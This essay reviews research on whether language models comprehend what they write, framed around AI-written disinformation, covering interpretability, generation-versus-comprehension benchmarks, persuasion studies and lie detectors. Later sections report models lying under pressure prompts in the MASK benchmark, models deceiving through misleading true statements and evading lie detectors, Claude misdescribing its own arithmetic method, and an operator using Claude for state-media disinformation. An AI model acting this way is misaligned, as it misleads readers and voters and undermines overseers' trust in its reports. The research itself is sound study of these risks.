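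Dennett thinks a machine with enough competence of the right kinds could understand what it writes. He told Big Think that people wrongly treat comprehension as the source of competence, when it is an effect of having many competences. Searle, by contrast, thinks that no amount of symbol manipulation adds up to understanding. On Dennett's view, whether a particular model understands the disinformation it writes depends on which competences it has and how they fit together.

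*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how divided researchers were around the time ChatGPT appeared. It cites a 2022 survey in which 51 per cent of the 480 language-technology researchers who answered agreed that a text-only model could in principle understand language, given enough data and computing power. Those who agreed may still have thought that no existing model understood anything.

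Mitchell and Krakauer also explained why good test scores had not settled the dispute. BERT, an early Google language model, scored almost as well as people on a test of choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. But words such as "not" were correlated with the right answer, and when researchers removed these cues, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer concluded that tests designed for people might not suit systems that can exploit enormous numbers of such correlations. They also asked whether doing this at a large enough scale should be called a new, nonhuman form of understanding rather than competence without comprehension.

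### Evidence from inside the models

If outputs can mislead, researchers can look instead at how a model produces them. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes this position to Ellie Pavlick, who argues that studying a model's internal representations is a better way to settle the question than thought experiments alone. Knowing how developers trained a model doesn't settle the question either. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue that people who conclude that a model can't have cognition because next-word prediction is simple misunderstand optimisation, since a simple goal can require complicated means.

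In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) organise the evidence around a common idea in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three levels of understanding.

The lowest level is conceptual understanding, which means connecting the different ways one thing can appear. The values that a network computes for each token form a point in a space with many dimensions, and some directions in that space, called features, seem to correspond to particular concepts. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active when the bridge came up in different phrasings, in several languages and in pictures, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. To test whether the feature affected what the model wrote, they fixed it at ten times its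 normal maximum. The model then steered every conversation to the bridge, and when asked about its own physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The next level is what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, which means connecting features in ways that match facts. Another Anthropic experiment, which they describe in a later paper, illustrates this well. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the details of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, nausea, abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver results, and asked which other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances", which is sensible because the symptoms suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect sight.

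The model could have reached its answer by associating the words in the question directly with it. The researchers traced which features activated which, and found that the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which the question never mentioned. These then activated features for other symptoms of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's answer changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented as possible causes.

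Principled understanding, the highest level, means finding a rule that makes memorised facts unnecessary. The clearest example comes from a small network that researchers trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. At first the network memorised its examples and failed on new ones. A researcher left it training during a holiday and came back to find that it now got the new ones right. Other researchers later worked out how. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding two angles, and going past the top starts again from zero, as on a clock. It uses several circles that turn at different speeds. In simplified form, for numbers $a$ and $b$ on a clock with $p$ hours, it scores each possible answer $c$ by

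$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

where each $k$ is one of the speeds. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. A wrong answer may come close on one circle but is unlikely to do so on all of them.

Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums and for questions such as what month is eight months after June. It treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and in later layers converts 14 to February.

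These experiments are hard to reconcile with the view that models only match surface patterns. But they cover only particular tasks, and the tracing method only approximates the model's computation. Researchers also still debate whether the standard tools for finding features identify what the model uses. A model that connects symptoms to pre-eclampsia has an internal basis for functional comprehension of that case, but the experiment does not show whether the model has the same kind of basis for other diagnoses, let alone for news stories.

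### Many mechanisms at once

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (September 2026), Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. A new panel of jurors arrives each morning, reads some of the notes that earlier panels left on a table, and adds its own. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge, but on the last day the jury has to give a single verdict. The panels correspond to the layers of the network, the notes to the features active in it, and the verdict to the next token. Queloz and Beckmann call this arrangement polyphony.

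When Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, and another uses only the last digits to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the method schools teach, which involves carrying the one. That method is correct, but Claude did not use it. Its ability to add and its ability to explain addition come from different mechanisms.

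A person who can explain a calculation can usually also do it and spot mistakes in it, and we take these abilities as signs of a single underlying understanding. Queloz and Beckmann argue that we can't safely assume the same of language models. A model may succeed at one task through machinery that doesn't help with a closely related one, or through a shortcut. For example, researchers who trained GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones found that it relied partly on actors' names, and swapping a name often reversed its classification.

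Failure is just as hard to interpret. One group trained a small model on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The model nearly always produced legal turns, but its performance dropped sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours, and some of its routes implied streets that could not exist. They concluded that it had come nowhere near recovering the city's map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the model's internal values. The model did badly on detours because the mechanism that tracked the taxi's position on the map went wrong. In other models, mechanisms that respond to how plausible a conclusion sounds override one that correctly detects whether the argument is logically valid.

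Finding one mechanism that could explain how a model does a task doesn't establish how the model does it, because there may be others. Researchers searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do a given task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. In twenty searches, they found several sets that worked and had little overlap.

One objection is that human brains also do many things at once, and that people discover how patchy their knowledge is when they try to explain how a zip or a toilet works. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, but reply that people's abilities still go together often enough for us to infer one from another, helped by education, pen and paper, and correction by others. Whether a given model's abilities go together has to be tested case by case. A model that writes a consistent false report may not be able to spot an inconsistency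 in someone else's, so both abilities have to be tested.

### Why it might matter whether a model understands

Queloz and Beckmann sort the debate into three camps. "Anthropomorphisers", among whom they count Piantadosi and Hill, and Mandelkern and Linzen, apply words like "understand" to language models without much adjustment. "Deflationists", such as Bender, prefer to talk about statistics and pattern-matching. "Indifferentists" think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good.

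Some argue, against the indifferentists, that people need to know whether a model understands what it writes in order to decide when to trust it. Suppose a model proposes an unusual diagnosis. The doctor knows that it scored 95 per cent on a medical test, but a model that relies on shortcuts could get the same score. She could check how it did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is wrong with this patient, and she doesn't know that yet. She needs to know whether the process that produced the model's earlier correct answers will also work for this patient.

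A deflationist might say that someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer about a disease should ask what kind of pattern-matching the model does, rather than whether it understands. Queloz and Beckmann reply that she then has to separate pattern-matching that follows the disease's real causes and effects from pattern-matching that follows superficial cues, because only the first kind deserves her trust. People ordinarily draw this distinction by asking whether someone understands, so the deflationist has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

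The argument is convincing about functional comprehension, because anyone who relies on a model in a new case has reason to care whether, and why, it can use the relevant content correctly. It is a much weaker answer to Searle, who stipulated that the Chinese room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. A person outside could trust them completely, and he still denied that the room understood. A deflationist who uses the word in Searle's sense can accept the doctor's distinction and still deny that models understand.

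Queloz and Beckmann say a model understands a subject when three conditions hold. It must contain "sound circuitry", whose structure roughly matches the parts of the subject that matter for the task. The case at hand must activate that circuitry and apply it correctly, and the circuitry must then control what the model writes. The understanding is deeper when the circuitry is more accurate and general, and firmer when the circuitry controls the output more reliably. A model can therefore understand something deeply and still often get it wrong, because the circuitry doesn't reliably control what it writes.

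This criterion is relative to a task, so a model can meet it for one part of a piece of writing and not for another. A model that writes the Tarnbeck story may have excellent machinery for how tabloid stories work and which details readers expect, but none for the state of the reservoir. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, it would understand tabloid writing but not the reservoir, and that may be enough for someone who only wants the story believed. The criterion is hard to apply to the largest models because nobody can fully reverse-engineer them. Queloz and Beckmann recommend combining partial evidence from inside these models with tests on unfamiliar cases.

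Indifferentism resembles the claim that we should judge misuse risk by what a model can produce, and that claim faces a problem like the doctor's. A risk assessor can test only some of the requests people will make. Knowing why a model succeeded or failed on those would help the assessor predict what it will do with the rest, even if the harm comes entirely from the outputs.

### What the proofs of 2026 change

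In 2019 GPT-2 could not add three and five. In 2025, Keller and Eisenmann report, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition whose problems have known solutions. In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous problems that no one had solved. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a solution that month to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

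This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have no functional comprehension at all. BERT's success disappeared when researchers removed a few telltale words, but a proof-checking program offers no such cues because it accepts only steps that follow logically. The training data also contained no finished proof for the models to copy. A sceptic can point out that thousands of agents with an automatic checker can make a great many mistakes and still succeed, so the result is weaker evidence about any one agent's comprehension. Even so, the agents had to combine definitions and earlier results correctly over a long argument, which is a large part of using mathematical content correctly.

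It is less clear how far this extends beyond mathematics. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a model's success with proofs is weak evidence about whether it understands a local election, where it may rely on different mechanisms and has no checker to correct its mistakes.

The proofs also do not settle whether models have referential understanding. A proof about the equations of fluid flow is valid whether or not anything in the model connects the word "water" to water. Supporters of conceptual role theory may say that in mathematics the relations between concepts are all there is to grasp, but there is more than that to grasp about polling stations and voters. Searle could say that the man in his Chinese room might have written the same proof by following rules.

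The proofs also don't show that a model grasps the significance of what it writes. A proof can be valid whether or not its author appreciates what the result is good for or whom it might affect. A model's ability to solve a problem about fluids therefore doesn't show whether, when writing the false flood report, it would appreciate that some people will lose their chance to vote.

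## How far apart are generating and comprehending when both are tested?

Researchers have tried to measure the gap between generating and comprehending by having a language model write something and then testing it on the same material. For the false polling-station report, they could ask the model which station the report is about, or which of four versions contradicts itself. A model that wrote the report well but failed these tests would have more generation capability than functional comprehension. The tests would not show whether the model had referential understanding or grasped the significance of what it wrote.

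Generation and comprehension scores can't simply be subtracted from each other. A reader's verdict on an article and a mark on a multiple-choice quiz are on different scales, and random guessing earns marks only on the quiz. Most researchers therefore compare models with people. The main studies, from 2023 to 2026, used news summaries, rhymes, games and debates rather than disinformation, so applying their results to false reports requires a further inference.

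### Writing a summary and choosing one

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that generative models can produce expert-like work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. They stated the hypothesis as

$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \implies u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

where $t$ is a task, $g$ is a score for generation, $u$ is a score for understanding and $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large margin. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a person and a model both write acceptable summaries 90 per cent of the time. Given a list of summaries, the person picks the right one 95 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent. The difference is 20 points, so the hypothesis holds for any margin smaller than that. The model still picks correctly three times out of four, which means that the hypothesis can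 be true of a model that understands a good deal.

West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models and now several generations old. In their selective test, a model had to answer a question in its own words and also pick the correct answer from a list. They used 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. Crowd workers judged whether the written answers were correct and took the multiple-choice tests themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers and worse at choosing them, and on 7, both models did.

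On a dataset of news summaries, GPT-4 chose the right summary 100 per cent of the time when the other options were about something else entirely, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People stayed accurate even with the subtle options. However, the researchers made subtle options for only two of the datasets, and GPT-4 had much less trouble with the other one, which involved dialogue. It made most of its mistakes when the options were long.

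In the interrogative test, a model answered questions about its own writing. For example, GPT-4 wrote an article to fit a summary and then had to pick the summary that best fit the article. Both models made frequent errors. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

The evidence about people in these comparisons is weaker than the evidence about models. In the interrogative test, the researchers assumed without checking that people can answer simple questions about their own writing. The assumption is plausible, and they found that people answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. In the selective test, the human answers came with the datasets, while crowd workers took the multiple-choice tests. The hypothesis is about a person who writes as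 well as the model, but the experiment did not test any such person on both tasks.

### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't safely assume a model that explains what a haiku is can also recognise one, as a teacher would normally assume of a student. In their first example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said that it did not. They call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, façades that create an illusion of something behind them.

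Their argument is about why exams work. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. If $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have, a "keystone" is a minimal set of questions $S$ for which

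$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \implies f = f^*$$

A person who answers every question in $S$ correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model may interpret the concept in a way that isn't in $F_h$, and then a perfect score is much weaker evidence that the model understands it.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. After each correct definition, the model had to classify examples of the concept, generate an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

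| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong | Best and worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% | 24% and 33% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 23% and 62% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 29% and 52% |

The second and third columns differ for classification because guessing gets half of those questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean guessing. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the numbers harder to read. But the post undoes the doubling by halving all three columns, which makes the models look better at generating and editing than they were.

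The post's main objection, which is more serious, is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people fail the same tasks after giving a correct definition. They relied on examples of failures that they judged a person who understood the concept would not make. They also ran a simulation in which a model had to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, but this predicted its later answers only slightly better than a correct definition alone.

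Some of the tasks were hard for reasons that had little to do with the concept being tested. In one, a model had to invent a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. In another, it had to write an example that showed two psychological biases and avoided a third. Many people who can define these concepts would probably fail at least once, and each model had only one attempt per concept. The classification task used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists voted on whether each author showed a given bias, which even experts could reasonably disagree about.

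As the rhyme example suggests, a model's answers can be checked against each other, without a human baseline. The researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31 per cent. The rate was much lower for models trained to reason at length before answering, at about 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and less than 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini.

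The reasoning models did poorly on a second test of self-agreement, in which each model wrote new questions related to one it had already answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers. About 33 per cent of o3-mini's grades were wrong or inconsistent with its answers, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-4o. Neither the paper nor the LessWrong post explains why the reasoning models did so much better on the first test.

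### Winning a debate and analysing it

Debating is closer to disinformation than writing haiku is, because a debater tries to change someone's mind. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2026) studied whether models that debate well can also analyse a debate. Their 2025 preprint describes 51 debates. In 38, a person argued with a model about a topic the person chose, such as whether cats are better than dogs or whether cannabis should be legal in the UK. In the other 13, two models argued with each other.

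Ten of the people debated ChatGPT. The other 28 debated GPT-4 Turbo with a formal dialogue model, a set of rules about when a debater may assert, question, challenge or withdraw a claim. Of these 28, 11 per cent, or about three people, said afterwards that they had changed their minds. The preprint gives 3 per cent for the ChatGPT group, which is less than one person if each of the ten debates had a different participant.

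Fifteen listeners then heard the debates as audio, in three groups of five. Listeners who didn't know AI was involved reported changing their position 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent for those who knew at least one debater might be a model and about 35 per cent for those who knew which debaters were models. With only five people in each group, one unusually open-minded listener could change a group's percentage a lot.

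To test comprehension, de Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators and four models label the same transcripts. The labels covered whether a debater gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant and consistent, whether the debater had dealt with counterarguments, how strong each argument was, and who won. They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. On the questions about arguments, the annotators' average agreement with one another was 0.86. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6 across models and questions, and no model averaged more than 0.3.

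The models often labelled an argument as having no reasons when the annotators thought it had some. They were also less consistent than people. The debater an annotator scored higher for argument strength was also the one they named as the winner 73 per cent of the time. The average for the models was 55 per cent, and for DeepSeek-R1 it was 35 per cent.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that models can argue convincingly without understanding the dialogue, but their design doesn't quite establish this. The debaters were ChatGPT, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4, while the models that labelled the transcripts were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used different models for the two tasks so that no model would favour its own side of a debate. Because no model did both tasks, the experiment shows only that some models debate well and others label transcripts badly.

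The annotators also had an advantage over the models. After a trial round, the researchers revised the instructions in response to the annotators' comments, which probably helped the annotators agree. The models received the same instructions and some examples, but had no part in writing the instructions. Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to follow the required answer format, which may indicate trouble with the task rather than with understanding the debate. The annotators' agreement about who had won was only 0.41, so a model that disagreed with them about the winner had not necessarily misunderstood the debate.

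*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found almost the opposite. It used debates with votes and information about the people involved to test whether models could tell strong arguments from weak ones, predict people's positions from their beliefs and demographics, and predict whether an argument would appeal to a particular person. Models did about as well as people on all three tasks, and the combined predictions of several models were better than people's.

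These results can both be right. De Wynter and Yuan tested whether a model could analyze an argument as a trained annotator would, while Rescala and colleagues came closer to testing whether it could tell what people find convincing. A good salesman may have the second skill without the first. Matching people is also a modest achievement if people are bad at the task. Still, someone who wants to spread a false story needs to know what will convince its readers much more than how to label its premises, and the models did well at judging what convinces people.

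### Persuasive writing and formal rules

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, asked the related question of whether the debaters people find most persuasive also argue best. They ran 192 debates among 13 computer science students and three models. Each model debated in three set-ups: alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database. All the debates were about UK government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare.

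For the first ranking, 3,234 people read pairs of short excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker, which gave 9,702 judgements. For the second, the software enforced formal rules about which replies a debater could make to which statements, and a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. If neither happened within the limit, the debate was a draw. The researchers turned both sets of results into rankings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ so that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ is

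$$p(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Two equally strong debaters each win half the time, while a debater who is stronger by 1 wins about 73 per cent of the time.

All nine model set-ups ranked above all 13 students for persuasiveness. Under the formal rules, a student came first and the order changed considerably:

| Set-up | Rank for persuasiveness | Rank under formal rules |
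|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, alone | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, team | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, team with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, alone | 9 | 12 |
| Grok 3, team | 4 | 3 |
| Grok 3, team with database | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, alone | 8 | 2 |
| Mistral Medium, team | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, team with database | 6 | 5 |

The two set-ups that readers found most persuasive fell the furthest. Robinson and colleagues conclude that models are more persuasive than they are logical, but the table supports this less strongly than their summary suggests. Six set-ups fell and three rose, and the models' average rank under the formal rules was still 8, compared with about 14 for the students. The paper's text also mentions six students in the top ten, but its full ranking has five.

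The formal ranking also may not measure logic. Each model judged whether it had conceded, so a stubborn model with bad arguments could avoid losing, while one trained to be agreeable might give in too easily. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neutral judge might produce a different ranking. Mistral Medium, which came second, was the only model that never debated a person. The debates covered only one topic, some of the students were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions, and the researchers did not test whether the two rankings differed by more than chance.

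The persuasiveness ranking is more reliable, although individual readers often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.188, not far above chance). Each pair of debaters received 42 judgements, so much of the disagreement averaged out, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers produced similar rankings. But neither ranking tests comprehension, because both are based on what the debaters wrote. A model could do badly under the formal rules because it argued carelessly, conceded too readily or misunderstood its opponent, and the ranking wouldn't show which.

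### Does a gap mean that there is no comprehension?

The results are consistent with some comprehension. In the potemkin study, models classified about 72 per cent of examples correctly, when guessing would have got 50 per cent. In the debate study, GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators on whether reasons were relevant and consistent reached a kappa of 0.6. De Wynter and Yuan attribute the higher scores to the models' tendency to choose the most common label, but kappa is designed to discount that, so a model that always gave the same label would score zero.

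Scores above chance don't prove comprehension either, since a model can reach them through shortcuts, as BERT did. Queloz and Beckmann suggest also testing whether a model can apply its understanding across different abilities.

Researchers also disagree about which of a model's abilities should count as comprehension. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, describes how Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimal numbers, then said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Zhang takes the explanation as evidence of comprehension and the wrong answer as a lack of competence. Mancoridis and colleagues would treat the same explanation as only the appearance of comprehension. *CORE* (2025), a paper on training models in mathematics, reports that models that had failed an exercise could usually recite the definition it depended on. Zhang and Mancoridis and colleagues would also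 disagree about whether reciting the definition shows comprehension.

The rhyme example fits neither label well. GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme correctly and recognised that its own word didn't rhyme. It failed only when it had to write a rhyming word. The selective test in *The Generative AI Paradox* counts recognising a correct answer as understanding, so by that standard GPT-4o understood the rhyme better than it could write it. People may cite the two papers for the same point, but some of their evidence shows gaps in opposite directions.

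The results do support Queloz and Beckmann's warning against inferring one of a model's abilities from another, at least for the models in these studies. We can't reliably infer from a model's fluent report about a closed polling station that it could analyse the report, or from its failure to label the premises in a debate that it couldn't write persuasively.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

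Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025. Even Robinson and colleagues, who published in August 2026, used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated any of the four main studies on the leading models of 2026, but researchers have run related tests on newer models.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compares how well models produce facts with how well they verify them. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on share prices, basketball scores, lottery numbers and music charts. When they asked GPT-5.4 for the score of a basketball game from around 2013, it was right about half the time. When they supplied a score and asked whether it was correct, GPT-5.4 accepted 80 per cent of the right scores and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones.

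Guessing would get half of the verification questions right and almost none of the scores, so these percentages are not directly comparable. But if we rescale verification so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 1, the average of 84 per cent becomes 0.68, still higher than 0.50. On these facts, GPT-5.4 was better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, models were better than people at producing answers but worse at recognising them. Davidson and colleagues did not test people, so their result doesn't refute the 2023 hypothesis, but it does show that producing an answer is not always easier for a model than recognising one.

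They also traced how such a gap develops by training smaller models on invented facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with enough training. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. If a polling station moved from a school to a library, a model in this state would name the library when asked where to vote, but would also agree with someone who said it was the school. Someone who read only what the model wrote would not see this failure of functional comprehension.

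Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar pattern with simple rules. They gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were better at judging whether a given word fitted the rule than at listing all the words that did. Both tasks were scored with F1, which is 1 when a model includes every right word and no wrong ones. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.259 higher on judging than on listing. When it reasoned first, the difference shrank to 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero.

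Reasoning helped less when there was no simple rule to apply. Chen and colleagues also had models write tests to check whether programs were correct, and compared this with having them judge the programs directly. Reasoning reduced the gap from 0.274 to 0.096 for Claude Opus but did not reduce it for GPT-5.1. More reasoning also did not close the gap in Davidson and colleagues' experiments on facts, perhaps because a model can check a list of words one at a time, but thinking for longer won't help it recall a basketball score it never learned properly.

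Developers can also train models to be more consistent. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) proposes FLORA, a method that adjusts a model so that the answers it prefers to write are also the ones it judges to be correct. Because a model may write one phrasing more readily than another simply because it is more common, FLORA subtracts a measure of how likely the model is to give the same answer when asked for an incorrect one. If a common phrase is likely in both cases, the effect of its popularity largely cancels out.

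The gap has narrowed on some tasks, particularly where a model can reason through a clear rule. On others, models comprehend better than they generate, which is the reverse of the 2023 paper's well-known finding. Models from 2026 may be much better than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 at analysing arguments, the kind of comprehension closest to persuasion, but the newer experiments did not test this, as they covered facts, word lists and computer programs.

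## Can a model tell that a text is harmful, and does that stop it?

Suppose the campaign worker's prompt mentions that the polling station is open. A model that refuses to write the flood report for that reason has represented the report's claim as false, recognised the request as harmful, and declined. Researchers can test these three steps separately, and a model can take one without taking the next.

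### Reading truth from a model's internal state

One test of the first step uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal values alone whether a statement is true. Researchers train it on the values the model computes near the end of statements they know to be true or false. If the probe also works on subjects it was not trained on, the model may contain a general marker of truth.

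Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes like this from about 6,000 simple statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model. On subjects left out of their training, the probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of statements correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun":

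| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on negations from the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent, and the probes in the last column did only a little better, even though they had been trained on the original version of every statement they were tested on. Levinstein and Herrmann think the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in the training sentences but is not truth, much as BERT's answers had depended on words such as "not".

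They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no true-or-false labels. Its probe $p$ looks at a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and training minimises the average over many such pairs of

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. But a probe that gives 0.97 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with one has a loss of only 0.0009, even though its output doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. Most of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did roughly this. Their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, although Burns and colleagues had often reported more than 80 per cent with other models and longer texts.

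Better training sentences might solve the problem with negation. A harder problem is that researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled. Nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed, so a probe could learn to detect common belief and still classify almost every sentence correctly. It would then fail on a false rumour that many people believe, where a truth probe would be most useful against disinformation.

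A probe can also extract information that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to having an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. Reversing his predictions gives good forecasts, but he doesn't believe them. They conclude that these probes had not found beliefs in language models, but leave open whether the models have any.

Newer detectors have similar problems. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models. When a prompt induced the model to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they appeared to believe, the three detectors that used internal values or output probabilities did much worse. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy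 theorist. Many of the probes they tested strongly tracked whether the model was following instructions, or how likely its response was, instead of whether the response was true.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss disinformation that contains no false statements, such as a real remark quoted out of context. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false.

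### Writing what it elsewhere treats as false

Researchers can also compare what a model writes in different situations, without examining its internals. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 examples, each with a factual claim, neutral questions about it, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false. For instance, a model might correctly answer a neutral question that 11.4 per cent of Americans were poor in 2020, then put the figure below 5 per cent in a press statement for an official who wants good news. Some pressure prompts explicitly ask for disinformation.

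The researchers asked each neutral question three times and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the answers were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no belief about the claim. They counted a lie only when the model had a consistent answer and contradicted it under pressure, so mistakes and evasions did not count as lies.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose results they list, the share of examples on which the model lied ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5 per cent. None of the ten was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate on the neutral questions (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty largely to developers'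 choices in design and later training.

Another language model did much of the scoring. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 86.4 per cent of 150 examples they had labelled by hand. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had lied in its earlier statements. Its answers matched the benchmark's result in 83.6 per cent of cases.

"Lie" may be too strong a word for some of these answers. Lying normally requires an intention to deceive, which the benchmark assumes from the scenario and does not measure. A model that writes a false press statement on request is more like a ghostwriter than someone lying to a friend. But the model gave one answer when asked neutrally and wrote something incompatible with it when the prompt called for that. This contradiction is enough to separate the first step from the third, and in Frankfurt's terms it makes these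 cases look more like lying than bullshit.

Anthropic describes a similar case from a real operation tied to Russian state media. An operator used Claude to produce claims that the model flagged as unverified, then told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The flag suggests that the model could distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones, which is part of functional comprehension. It is not evidence that the model represented the claims as false, because an unverified claim can still be true. But a caveat only helps readers if it stays in the text, and the operator could have deleted it by hand.

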